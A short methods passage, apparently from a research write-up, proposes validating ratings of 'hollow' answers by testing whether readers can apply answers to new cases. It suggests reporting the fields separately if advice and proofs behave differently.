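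Evidence from outside the ratings could help with such disputes. Wallach and colleagues recommend checking whether a measurement predicts something related that it does not include. To check hollow rates this way, a researcher could ask readers to apply each answer to a new case. If readers are equally unable to apply answers just below the content threshold in all four fields, the threshold probably marks a similar failure in each. If they can use the "hollow" advice but not the "hollow" proofs, the study should report the two fields separately.
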